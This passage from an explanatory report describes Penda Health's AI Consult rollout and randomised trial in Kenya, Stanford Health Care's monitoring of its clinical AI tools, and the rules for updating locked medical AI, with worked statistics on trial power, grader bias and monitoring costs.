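Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first tried running the check when a patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. Checking after each field let officers change their minds earlier, but it caused a new problem. If a red alert about the main complaint appeared while an officer was typing clinical notes, the software treated the click that dismissed the alert as leaving the notes field. It then checked the half-written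 notes and could raise another red alert. Penda's testers got stuck in a cycle of pop-ups until engineers stopped dismissed alerts from triggering new checks.

Red alerts were also too frequent because the model flagged gaps in patients' histories. The gaps were real, but filling all of them would have required far more detailed notes than Penda's officers normally write. Penda responded by rewriting the definitions and examples in the prompt, because AI Consult has no numerical threshold like the one the vendor of Aberdeen's breast-screening tool could raise. Penda made the criteria for histories more lenient but kept missing vital signs as a red alert.

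Other changes made the colours more useful. Penda's first design showed only red alerts, so it couldn't raise moderate concerns without interrupting officers. It also had no green tick, so officers waited in case an alert was coming.

Some problems appeared only after launch. Clinicians complained in surveys and online discussions that the tool asked for tests their clinics couldn't do. It also raised alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take, according to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025). When Penda's staff sat in on consultations at every clinic, they saw advice arriving too late to use, because many clinicians were now using the model at the same time. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.

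Clinicians could also rate each response. The share of negative ratings fell from about 13% in the first two weeks to between 4% and 7%. But clinicians rated only one response in eight, so the figure is weak evidence of what they thought of the rest. Njeri told NPR that she finds the advice helpful about half the time, though it is seldom wrong.

### Getting clinicians to act on the alerts

On 30 January 2025, Penda switched on version 2 for a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. It ran in shadow mode for the other half, so Penda could count the alerts those clinicians would have received.

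Its main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which at least one part of the record was still red at its last check. In the first weeks, the rate was between 35% and 40% in both groups. Clinicians apparently took little notice of the alerts, although Penda reviewed the alerts and thought most were sound.

On 1 March, Penda therefore began what it calls active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, and leaders discussed real cases in which an alert had improved care. Penda showed each clinician their own left-in-red rate and how it ranked against their peers'. It also asked clinicians who wrote their notes after the patient left to write them during the visit, when an alert could still affect care. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

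A clinician can clear a red alert by changing the treatment or by changing only the notes. If the model flags an antibiotic, the clinician can withdraw it or type in a symptom that seems to justify it. Ranking clinicians by their left-in-red rate gives them some incentive to choose whichever is quicker. Korom and colleagues checked whether the colours corresponded to the quality of care, as judged by doctors from the notes. Doctors found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits where the diagnosis check ended in red, 35% where it ended in yellow and 21% where it ended in green, but for tests the colours were unrelated to errors. Even when the treatment check ended in green, doctors found treatment errors in 34% of visits.

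The share of visits in which the first check was red also fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes. Clinicians may also have learned to write notes that the model was less likely to flag.

How much active deployment contributed is uncertain. Treatment errors were 4% lower with the tool in the first month and 13% lower afterwards. But Penda also fixed the delays during that first month, and clinicians later had more experience with the tool. Based on a rough test using the published intervals, a gap this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time if the true effect were the same in both periods.

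### The quality-improvement study

The rollout was also a study of probably 39,579 visits. The paper counts 20,589 visits with the tool and 18,990 without it, but OpenAI's account swaps two digits in the first figure, giving 20,859 and raising the total to 39,849. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. A score of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as a clinically meaningful error. Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rate the notes. The table shows the main period from 1 March to 18 April 2025, with error rates calculated from the reductions and numbers needed to treat that the researchers reported.

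| | Error rate without the tool | Error rate with it | Reduction, rated by doctors | Rated by GPT-4.1 | Rated by o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28% | 19% | 32% | 47% | 46% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 19% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 22% | 19% |

The doctors' ratings are fairly good evidence that the tool improved something, because Penda assigned clinicians at random and the raters were blinded. It is harder to tell whether the tool improved care or only the records. A clinician who asks about allergies but doesn't write down the answer appears to have made an error, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill such gaps. Errors in history-taking, where a missing note is easiest to mistake for missing care, fell the most. By the end of the study, the median note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it.

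The doctors also often disagreed about what counted as an error. When pairs of doctors rated the same visit, their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This disagreement makes the results less precise, but it shouldn't favour either group.

The language models' ratings are more open to bias. Clinicians with AI Consult revised their notes until one OpenAI model stopped flagging problems, and two other OpenAI models then graded the result. The researchers acknowledge this problem but point out that the models agreed with doctors more often than doctors agreed with each other. Even so, a model can agree with doctors on most visits and still rate notes slightly too highly when a similar model has influenced them. A hospital that wants to use a language model as a grader should compare its ratings with doctors' ratings separately for visits with and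 without the tool.

OpenAI had an interest in the outcome. It funded the study, selected the doctors and took part in the analysis, and 7 of the 18 authors worked for it.

Patients in the group with the tool did not report a significantly better recovery. When Penda phoned patients eight days after the visit, 3.8% in this group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group (p = 0.23). Fewer than 40% of patients responded, so even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret.

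Staff also filed 12 patient-safety reports, 7 about patients in the group with the tool and 5 about patients in the other group. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. Two of the reports concerned deaths. An infant with low oxygen levels died early in the rollout after the tool had recommended oxygen. Red alerts were not reliably visible at the time, so the clinician may not have seen them. A young adult with chest pain died in the shadow-mode group, where the tool had flagged the danger but nobody could see the alerts. Such cases make the ethical objection to withholding alerts a practical concern, although they don't show that seeing the alerts would have saved either patient.

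### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a trial to test whether version 2 helped patients, and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

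The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, 52 to use the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. They randomised officers rather than patients so that what officers learned from the alerts would not affect the control group. Some of that learning may have affected it anyway, because the earlier rollout had ended only four days before the trial. Any control officer who had used the tool then would have kept the habits they learned from it.

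The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered return visits with unresolved symptoms, unplanned care at a higher level, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or a death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two family physicians independently assessed each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

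Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it. The 95% confidence interval for this odds ratio, 0.55 to 1.08, includes 1, so the difference is not statistically significant.

#### Why the counts and the adjusted figure disagree

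The raw counts give an odds ratio of 1.08, slightly against the tool, while the adjusted figure favours it, so accounts of the trial can seem to contradict each other. NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is the adjusted reduction in the odds. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw rates of 2.2% and 2.0%.

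The two figures can point in opposite directions if clinics differ in how often treatment fails and the groups are unevenly spread across them. Here is an invented example with two clinics:

| | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Failures at clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Failures at clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Failures at both | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

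The tool does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attend the clinic where failure is more common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Adjusting for clinic means comparing patients within each clinic and then combining the comparisons.

The trial's groups were unevenly spread across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 with it and 585 without. Randomising 103 officers can easily produce such gaps, since all the patients an officer sees at a clinic go into the same group. Adjusting for the officer also matters, because a few officers with many patients and an unusual number of failures could otherwise dominate the count.

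The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but the result is fragile because adjustment changes its direction. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This agreement adds less support than it seems to, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so the estimates are not independent.

### Better notes and ignored alerts

The tool did improve the notes. Family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits without knowing which officers had used it. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. However, officers could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so some of the higher ratings may reflect the model's writing.

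More specific measures of care showed no clear benefit. Among patients with a fever, 42% received the correct antibiotic treatment with the tool and 46% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Correct treatment included giving no antibiotics when none were needed. Officers using the tool were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents per patient that the language model cost. However, Agweyu and colleagues calculated this saving after the trial, and it doesn't count the cost of building and supporting the tool.

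The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and the officers' responses to them.

| Physicians' rating of the advice | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |

The last two rows make up 4.2% of the alerts. This figure can't be compared directly with the 7.8% for version 1, because the earlier panel used different questions and reviewed whole responses to all kinds of visits. Like positive predictive value, the review covers only cases the tool flagged, so it doesn't show how many dangerous mistakes the tool missed.

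Of the 1,000 cases, officers fully followed the advice in 195, partly followed it in 573 and did not follow it in 232. The physicians thought the officer's decision was unjustified in 716. So even when the tool identified a serious problem and gave sound advice, patients often received only part of the benefit. Unlike Penda's rollout, the trial offered no additional incentives to use the tool. This made the trial more realistic for other clinics but may have made the effect smaller.

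Six patients died and 27 were admitted to hospital during the trial. An independent review found no link between these events and the tool. In the main analysis, 14 patients in the group with the tool and 17 in the group without it died or were admitted to hospital. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but the interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data are compatible with anything from a large reduction in the odds to nearly double the odds. The researchers call the tool "safe" in the paper's summary, which is a stronger claim than these data support. Later in the paper, they say that the lack of a difference isn't evidence that the two groups were equally safe.

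### How many patients a trial would need

The trial was designed to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Few medical interventions halve the failure rate in general practice, let alone a tool whose advice clinicians are free to ignore. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, which is about what the adjusted odds ratio implies, takes many more patients:

patients per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.020 × 0.980 + 0.015 × 0.985) / (0.020 − 0.015)² ≈ 10,800

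The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

The formula treats patients as independent, but patients of the same officer have somewhat similar outcomes. The researchers adjusted for this by multiplying their sample size by 1.5. With the same adjustment, a trial would need about 16,200 patients per arm, or 32,400 in total, even if none dropped out. The actual trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a fall to 1.5%.

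Hospital admissions and deaths were rarer still, affecting about 0.37% of the control group. Detecting a 25% reduction in them would take about 60,000 patients per arm before allowing for clustering. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people. NPR presents this as the number for treatment failures, but it fits hospital admissions and deaths better.

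Penda sees enough patients to reach such numbers within months. Following up with those patients is harder, since Penda's routine calls reach fewer than half of them, and the trial employed research assistants to call repeatedly.

### No benefit, or one too small to see?

The results could mean that the tool doesn't help patients. Neither the raw counts nor the specific checks on antibiotics and blood pressure show improvement. If officers mainly wrote better notes, there is no reason to expect patients to have recovered sooner.

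They could also mean the tool helps slightly. Across the whole group, Agweyu and colleagues estimate 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The interval for the adjusted odds ratio narrowly excludes a halving of failures.

If a treatment error doubles a patient's risk of treatment failure, reducing treatment errors from 57% to 49% of visits, as in the earlier study, would lower the failure rate only from 2.0% to roughly 1.9%. A trial would need around 300,000 patients per arm to detect that difference. On these assumptions, an odds ratio of 0.77 looks optimistic, though the true effect could be larger if the tool mostly prevents the most dangerous errors.

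A third possibility is that the tool improved decisions in ways that treatment failure within 14 days doesn't capture. Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's account that many conditions seen in primary care clear up on their own. A patient with a cold recovers with or without a needless antibiotic. Some benefits also take longer than two weeks to appear. Njeri describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold until a yellow alert about his heart rate led her to listen to his chest. She heard signs of a heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. If she had sent him home, his cold might have cleared up, and the visit could have counted as a success under the trial's measure.

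A clinic that tracked only how many patients later sought care elsewhere could wrongly conclude that careful prescribing was making its care worse. In the earlier study, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients who expected medicine were less satisfied when they didn't receive it.

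AI Consult seems more likely to have had a small benefit, partly hidden by the short follow-up, than no benefit. Physicians in both studies rated decisions made with the tool higher, and most of the red alerts they reviewed contained sound advice. But this reasoning assumes that better notes lead to better health, which the trial did not confirm. Penda can reasonably keep a cheap tool that its staff find useful, but it can't claim that the tool has improved patients' health.

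### When the language model changes

The trial tested one combination of GPT-4o, prompt, record software and staff habits. Penda designed AI Consult so that changing the model would not require rebuilding the rest, and the model may have changed between the two studies. OpenAI dates the version in the earlier study to August 2024, while Agweyu and colleagues list a May 2025 release for the trial. The trial began in April 2025, so unless that release date is imprecise, the version also changed after the first patients had enrolled.

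OpenAI has since released several newer models. *Nature Medicine* published the trial 11 months after the last patient enrolled. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, from May 2026, did substantially better than GPT-5.3 Instant, from March, on the company's own health tests, which use written conversations. Agweyu and colleagues accept that their results are a benchmark for one point in time and expect newer models to reason better.

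A more capable model would not necessarily improve AI Consult. Penda adjusted its prompt until GPT-4o raised a tolerable number of red alerts. With the same prompt, a more thorough model might find more genuine gaps in the notes, raise more alerts and bring back the alert fatigue Penda had worked to remove. It might also be slower, and Penda had chosen GPT-4o partly for its speed. Similarly, the scanner upgrade in Aberdeen made an old threshold unsuitable.

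With a new model, clinicians will probably still ignore many alerts unless someone encourages them to respond, and treatment failures will still be rare. But the share of unsafe advice and the effect on errors have to be measured again.

*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, with Kenyan clinicians on 507 written cases. Physicians rated the answers for accuracy, safety and local suitability. A test like this is a useful first check because it can rule out a model that gives dangerous advice, but it can't show how officers will respond to the model during a busy shift.

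Penda could then run the new model in shadow mode beside the old one, compare how often each raises a red alert, and ask physicians to rate a sample of those alerts. Reviewing 1,000 red alerts from each model would reliably detect a rise in unsafe advice from 4.2% to about 7%, but detecting a rise to 6% would take about 2,300 from each. If the new model passed, Penda could give it to a random half of its officers first, as it did with version 2. Penda would have to decide on such checks itself, because Kenya's medical-device regulator ruled that the product was outside its remit, so updates need no formal approval.

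Penda's clinicians were still using AI Consult in 2026, since NPR's July report says the infant's visit took place a few months earlier. NPR names GPT-4o as the model in the trial but doesn't identify the one in use now, so it isn't clear how closely the published safety figures describe the current tool.

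## Stanford Health Care: monitoring many AI systems at once

Stanford Health Care uses one framework to monitor whether all its AI tools run, whether their output is right and whether anyone benefits. The results have led it to change how staff use one tool, expand another and recommend dropping a language model. Most of its evidence about accuracy comes from clinicians, who give feedback on only a small share of the output. Penda could test AI Consult in a large trial, but a hospital with dozens of tools can't run a trial for each one.

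### Integrity, performance and impact

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework, which covers predictive models and generative AI (software that produces text). Each tool has a plan that specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act if it changes, and how. The staff roles in the table come from *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the paper by the consultancy OwnYourAI.

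| | What Stanford measures | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Errors, delays, outages, missing data | Data and IT engineers |
| Performance | Accuracy, drift, agreement with clinicians | Data scientists and specialists in clinical data |
| Impact | Use of the output, follow-up care, time saved, cost | Business analysts and the department that owns the tool |

The software logs errors and delays with every request. People review the slower measurements monthly, quarterly or yearly, according to OwnYourAI. Managers then decide whether to retrain, reconfigure or retire the tool.

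Some faults produce no error message. To catch these, Stanford keeps a set of test cases for each of its language-model tools, with the patient records and the answers that clinicians consider correct. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff periodically extract some of these records again and compare them with the originals. If the new copy lacks laboratory results that the old one contained, the data feed has a fault. Staff also rerun the test cases whenever a vendor updates or withdraws a language model.

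### A predictive model with a workflow problem

One of Stanford's predictive models flags patients who may have undiagnosed peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs and can lead to amputation. The model went live on 15 May 2025 and uses diagnoses, procedures, laboratory results and prescriptions. According to *Stanford develops AI tool to identify peripheral artery disease* (Tsering, 2025), flagged patients answer questions about symptoms online or when they arrive for an appointment. If they have symptoms, the software notifies their primary-care doctor, who can refer them for a test that compares blood pressure in the legs and arms.

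Patients can drop out at every step. Suppose the model flags 1,000 people, 40% answer the questions, half of those report symptoms, and doctors refer half of that group. Then 100 people get the test. If staff raise the response rate to 60%, 150 get it, even though the model hasn't changed.

Stanford seems to have had a problem of this kind. OwnYourAI reports that some process measures fell short of their thresholds, so staff changed the workflow and the examination rate improved. The summary gives no figures. Retraining the model probably wouldn't have helped, because it would not have made patients answer the questions or doctors refer them. However, more testing is only a proxy for fewer amputations. The hospital also can't easily count the cases the model misses, because patients who aren't flagged may never be tested.

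A generative tool that screens inpatients for hospice care shows a similar gap between agreement and action. Clinicians agreed with 81% of the suggestions on which they gave feedback, but Shah and colleagues report that only 20% of the patients clinicians confirmed were later referred to inpatient hospice care. Some patients may have declined and others may have gone home first, so the low referral rate doesn't necessarily mean that the tool failed. OwnYourAI reports that Stanford expanded the tool's use after a review. According to *How to Monitor AI Model Performance in Healthcare*, a guide by the software vendor Censinet, Stanford adjusts or retires the tool if clinicians mark too many suggestions "Not relevant".

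### A language model that triages surgical patients

Stanford's surgeons share the care of medically complicated patients with hospitalists, doctors who specialise in treating people in hospital. Hospitalists used to pick these patients from the surgical schedule. Since 22 September 2025, a tool called SCM Navigator has read the anaesthesia notes and medication lists of the next day's patients and labelled each patient "Affirmative", "Maybe" or "Negative", with a short explanation. A hospitalist can then record whether they expect to help with the patient's care.

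Wang, Keyes and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment and Evaluation of an EHR-integrated, Large Language Model-Powered Tool to Triage*, first tested the tool on 232 past cases that three reviewers had labelled together. The language model they chose, OpenAI's o3-mini, identified 91% of suitable patients, with a specificity of at least 95%. Hospitalists had identified only 55% at the time.

By February 2026 the tool had triaged 6,193 cases and flagged 1,582 (26%) as Affirmative or Maybe. Doctors recorded a decision in 1,077 cases (17%). Measured against those decisions, the tool's sensitivity was 94% and its specificity was 74%.

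Neither figure describes all 6,193 cases, because doctors responded more often when the tool had flagged a patient. The published rates imply that about 45% of the cases with feedback were flagged. In that group, doctors agreed with 58% of the flags and thought the tool had missed about 3.2% of the unflagged patients. Applying those rates to all the cases gives about 917 suitable patients among the 1,582 flagged, and 147 among the 4,611 who were not:

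estimated sensitivity = 917 / (917 + 147) ≈ 86%

The same adjustment raises specificity to about 87%. This assumes that the cases with feedback are typical of the flagged and unflagged groups they come from, which may not be true. For example, the tool automatically labels outpatients as Negative, and doctors had little reason to comment on them. If the tool missed few patients in that group, its sensitivity is above 86%.

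The apparent fall in specificity after launch is also hard to interpret because the label changed. Before launch, the label was an answer that three reviewers had agreed on, but afterwards it was one busy doctor's decision. In the earlier test, such decisions had missed nearly half of the suitable patients. Wang and colleagues reviewed 15 patients whom doctors had rejected as not complicated enough and whom the hospitalists never saw, and found that six clearly met the criteria. The doctors could also see the tool's recommendation before they answered, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

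The reasons for disagreement were more useful than the totals. Among the 203 apparent false alarms, doctors considered 76 patients not complicated enough. Another 30 needed a level of care that the hospitalists don't provide, often intensive care, and 22 were under a surgical service they don't cover. Better instructions or another check could prevent many of the alarms in the last two groups. Of the 19 patients the tool appeared to miss, the language model misapplied clear criteria in only two cases, and incomplete criteria explained seven.

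Wang and colleagues kept the instructions fixed during the study, so they did not test whether the proposed corrections work. They conclude that the tool triages patients "accurately and safely". The evidence on accuracy is reasonable, but they did not measure whether patients had fewer complications.

### Checking free text

SCM Navigator chooses from three answers, so a doctor can mark its choice right or wrong. ChatEHR, the system it runs on, also has a chat window where clinicians can ask anything about a patient's record. Stanford opened the chat window to about 7,000 doctors and other senior clinicians in September 2025, and 1,075 had completed the required training when Shah and colleagues wrote their account. The clinicians' questions fell into 849 clusters of tasks, too many for the hospital to prepare a test for each. Stanford combines several methods to monitor the answers.

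#### User ratings

Clinicians can give each answer a thumbs up or down, but only about 5% of users do. Two-thirds of their ratings are positive. The share varies by task, from 73% for summaries of a patient's history to 96% for questions about what is delaying a discharge. These differences help Stanford decide where to look for errors. But users may mostly rate answers that delight or annoy them, and they can't see what a summary has left out unless they read the record. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, by Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Google, warns that complaints and reports of harm are unlikely to be enough on their own.

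#### Automated graders

Stanford's automated check breaks each summary into separate claims and compares each one with the patient's record. A claim counts as a hallucination if the record doesn't support it and as an inaccuracy if the record contradicts it. For example, "The patient had a knee replacement in 2019" is a hallucination if the record mentions no such operation and an inaccuracy if it gives the year as 2016.

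Shah and colleagues ran the check on a 10% sample of conversations from September to December 2025, which included 719 summaries. On average, a summary contained 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies. Half the summaries had at most one unsupported claim. If the sample was typical, the chat window produced about 7,100 summaries in under three months, with more than 16,000 unsupported claims. A wrong date in an old note and a wrong drug dose count equally, so the total is a poor measure of danger.

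The method can't find omissions because it checks only what the summary contains. It also treats the record as correct, though the record may be wrong, and the grader can make mistakes. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues recommend using a grader from a different model family than the model that wrote the text, and comparing its judgements with those of human experts.

The check has nevertheless changed what Stanford uses. In *Trust but verify*, a talk about the system, Keyes (2025) describes a report for August in which an older model, GPT-4o mini, hallucinated much more often than the other models. His team recommended replacing it. The model had also done poorly in the tests for SCM Navigator, where it identified only 23% of suitable patients.

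#### Human review

Clinicians judge more reliably than automated graders whether an error matters, but their time is expensive. If checking one summary against the record takes a doctor 10 minutes, reviewing all 719 sampled summaries would cost about $14,400 at $120 an hour, the figure Stanford uses for a doctor's time. By comparison, the language models behind the chat window cost about $4,500 over three months. Even a sample that large can miss rare dangers. If one summary in 1,000 contains a life-threatening error, a sample of 719 has nearly a 50% chance of including none of them.

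Reviewers also disagree, as the doctors who graded visits for AI Consult did. Stanford used software to sort questions by task, and two clinicians agreed with its choices for only about 70% to 74% of a sample of 100 questions.

#### Error categories and test cases

Sorting errors into categories can show how to prevent them. In the chat pilot, reviewers found that most errors in the summaries involved the order of events, numerical values, who had done what, or the overall purpose of a patient's care. A developer can respond to errors in the order of events by making dates clearer in the data sent to the model. But categories depend on what reviewers notice, and one error can fit several categories.

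Test cases with agreed answers are easy to rerun, so they are useful for comparing old and new models. But they cover only the tasks that someone thought to include, and clinicians' questions change as they get used to a tool. Developers also have to repeat each test to see how much the answers vary, because a single good result may be luck. KFF Health News reports that an application for finding genetic literature, tested by Mass General Brigham, gave different results when staff repeated the same question within a short time. Stanford's ensemble method for head scans doesn't need agreed answers, but it was designed for tools that report whether an abnormality is present.

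### Why staff need monitoring too

Stanford uses clinicians' judgement to check its software. Keyes says a rising rate of disagreement with the software suggests that something is wrong, such as a change in how staff write their notes. A falling rate can be just as worrying, since it may mean that staff have stopped checking the output. Shah and colleagues list this tendency to defer to software (automation bias) among the risks of using AI.

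People can also lose a skill they no longer practise. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. Researchers in Poland reported in 2025 that after clinics introduced this AI, their doctors detected fewer precancerous growths when working without it than they had before. Doctors who get used to the highlights may search less carefully when they're absent.

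The study compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after AI was introduced, so it is weak evidence that AI caused the fall in the detection rate. Doctors may have been busier in the later period, or the patients may have changed. For example, if doctors find growths in 40% of high-risk patients and 20% of others, and half of the patients examined without AI are high-risk, the detection rate in that group is 30%. If clinics then use AI mainly for high-risk patients, so that only a quarter of those examined without it are high-risk, the rate falls to 25% with no loss of skill. Randomly assigning patients to colonoscopy with or without AI would prevent this kind of selection.

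Despite these doubts, a hospital has good reason to check how well its staff work without the software, because it will depend on their skill whenever the software fails. For colonoscopy, it could track each doctor's detection rate in a random set of procedures done without the AI, although those patients would lose any benefit from it.

The check is easier for SCM Navigator. Hospitalists could assess a random tenth of the surgical schedule before seeing the tool's labels, then look at the labels in time to correct any mistake. Their first answers would show whether they can still identify suitable patients. Those answers would also give Stanford a fairer measure of the tool's accuracy, since neither the tool's advice nor the doctors' choice of which cases to comment on could influence the result.

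### What monitoring costs

Shah and colleagues put the running cost of ChatEHR's chat window at about $1,500 a month, or 16 cents a query. They estimate that it saves time worth $2.2 million a year, assuming that 100 people each make three queries a day and that every query saves 10 minutes. They did not measure the time saved per query. If it is 3 minutes, the estimate drops to about $660,000 a year. If users verify each answer against the record, as they are trained to, some queries may save no time.

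One of Stanford's automated tools spares case managers from reviewing about 120 charts a day, roughly four hours of work, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the time saved doesn't translate directly into other work done.

Staff time is the larger expense. Nigam Shah, Stanford's chief data scientist, told KFF Health News that auditing two models for fairness and reliability took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months. When Keyes was asked how to review output by hand at scale, he said that Stanford's users are clinicians, so the hospital can "kind of require them" to give feedback in return for the tools. Stanford has received feedback on 17% of triaged cases and from 5% of chat users, so it evidently has not enforced this requirement.

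The workload grows quickly at other large hospitals. TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management* reports that Inova Health, in Virginia, has about 70 AI features in use and adds 12 or more each month. Mount Sinai in New York has more than 100 live uses of AI. Stanford's audits took about 58 hours each. At that rate, auditing Inova's existing features would take some 4,000 hours, or two full-time employees for a year, and auditing the new ones would take about four more employees. This may overstate the auditing work, since many features are simpler than the models Stanford audited, but the features would also need monitoring after the audit.

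### How many hospitals do it

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI in 2024. The review takes this figure from a national survey and also describes 47.4% as a majority, so the 58.1% is only a rough guide.

A survey answer also gives little information about how well a hospital monitors its AI. In the interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, most institutions used ad hoc methods. An informatics chief at a large academic hospital recalled that his organisation had monitored nothing about five years earlier, and that it began by checking each tool once a year. A hospital that makes only yearly checks can truthfully report that it monitors its AI, but it could take months to notice a fault like the one that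 followed Aberdeen's scanner upgrade.

Hospitals can start with a few practical measures, as the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) did for its AI scribe, which drafts notes from conversations with patients. UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring* describes a quick process for agreeing on feasible measures of immediate concerns such as safety, fairness and the effect on work. Someone also has to be responsible for the results. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement describes organisations that assign each model to a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist, but says most health systems don't yet have the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring.

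### Central platforms and smaller hospitals

Inova used to keep its AI inventory in spreadsheets and rely on separate reports from vendors, which made tools hard to compare. It now uses a platform from Signal 1 that combines the inventory, approvals and monitoring. At first, staff had to choose the data connections and measures for each tool individually. Inova and Signal 1 then created standard sets of measures for different types of AI, and staff add whatever else a tool needs. Jon McManus, Inova's chief data and AI officer, says the standard sets cover about 95% of what a tool usually needs.

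A common platform can save a lot of repeated work and makes it harder to forget a tool. The evidence for this platform is still thin. Inova helped develop it, and McManus's figure is his own estimate. Adding tools to the monitoring module took roughly six to eight weeks, even with the company's help. Mount Sinai is trying the platform on four very different technologies and will expand its use only if it matches the results of the hospital's existing checks and takes less staff time. Neither hospital has yet shown that the platform catches more faults or prevents harm to patients.

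Smaller hospitals may not be able to afford the same approach. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that effort and cost are obstacles for health systems with limited resources, and Conteh and colleagues list unequal governance capacity among the main gaps in US oversight. Suppose a platform and an analyst to run it cost $300,000 a year. A hospital with 70 tools would pay about $4,300 per tool, while a hospital with six would pay $50,000 per tool. A cheaper licence would help, but the smaller hospital would still need someone who can investigate an alarm.

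Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration, said he did not believe any US health system could validate an AI algorithm used in its own clinical care, KFF Health News reported in January 2025. Stanford's work since then suggests that a rich academic hospital can do at least part of this validation, but Stanford had software engineers, data scientists and university researchers available.

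Small hospitals could reduce the cost of designing a monitoring plan by sharing an analyst and borrowing standard measures such as Inova's. They would still have to connect their own records and find out whether their staff act on each tool's output. A hospital that can't do this for every tool can adopt fewer of them, starting with those whose errors staff would notice quickly.

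## Rules for updating medical AI and reporting its failures

Stanford's staff could recommend replacing a language model as soon as their own checks showed that it was unreliable. A hospital that finds a fault in a commercial AI device usually has to wait for the maker to change the software, and the maker may need a regulator's permission. The US lets makers get permission for some changes in advance, which allows faster repairs, but small losses of accuracy that are each within the rules can add up to a large one. Regulators learn about failures mainly from reports of injuries and malfunctions, and a gradual loss of accuracy rarely leads to such a report.

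### Why most medical AI is locked

A locked model gives the same output for the same input until its maker releases a new version. Farhad Abtahi, a researcher at Sweden's Karolinska Institutet, told the Greek news site Newsbeast that most AI medical devices are locked after approval, so any improvement requires retraining and validation. Regulators approve a device based on tests of one version. If the model kept learning from every patient, hospitals would soon be using a version that had not been tested.

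Lee (2026) distinguishes models that adjust themselves almost continuously from models that their makers retrain and release at intervals. The second kind is easier to regulate because there is a finished version to test before it affects any patient.

Lawrence Tallon, head of Britain's device regulator, the MHRA, has said of AI products that "they learn, they adapt, they drift", according to Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up*. A locked product doesn't learn or adapt, but its accuracy can still drift because patients and equipment change, as happened with Aberdeen's mammography tool after the scanner upgrade.

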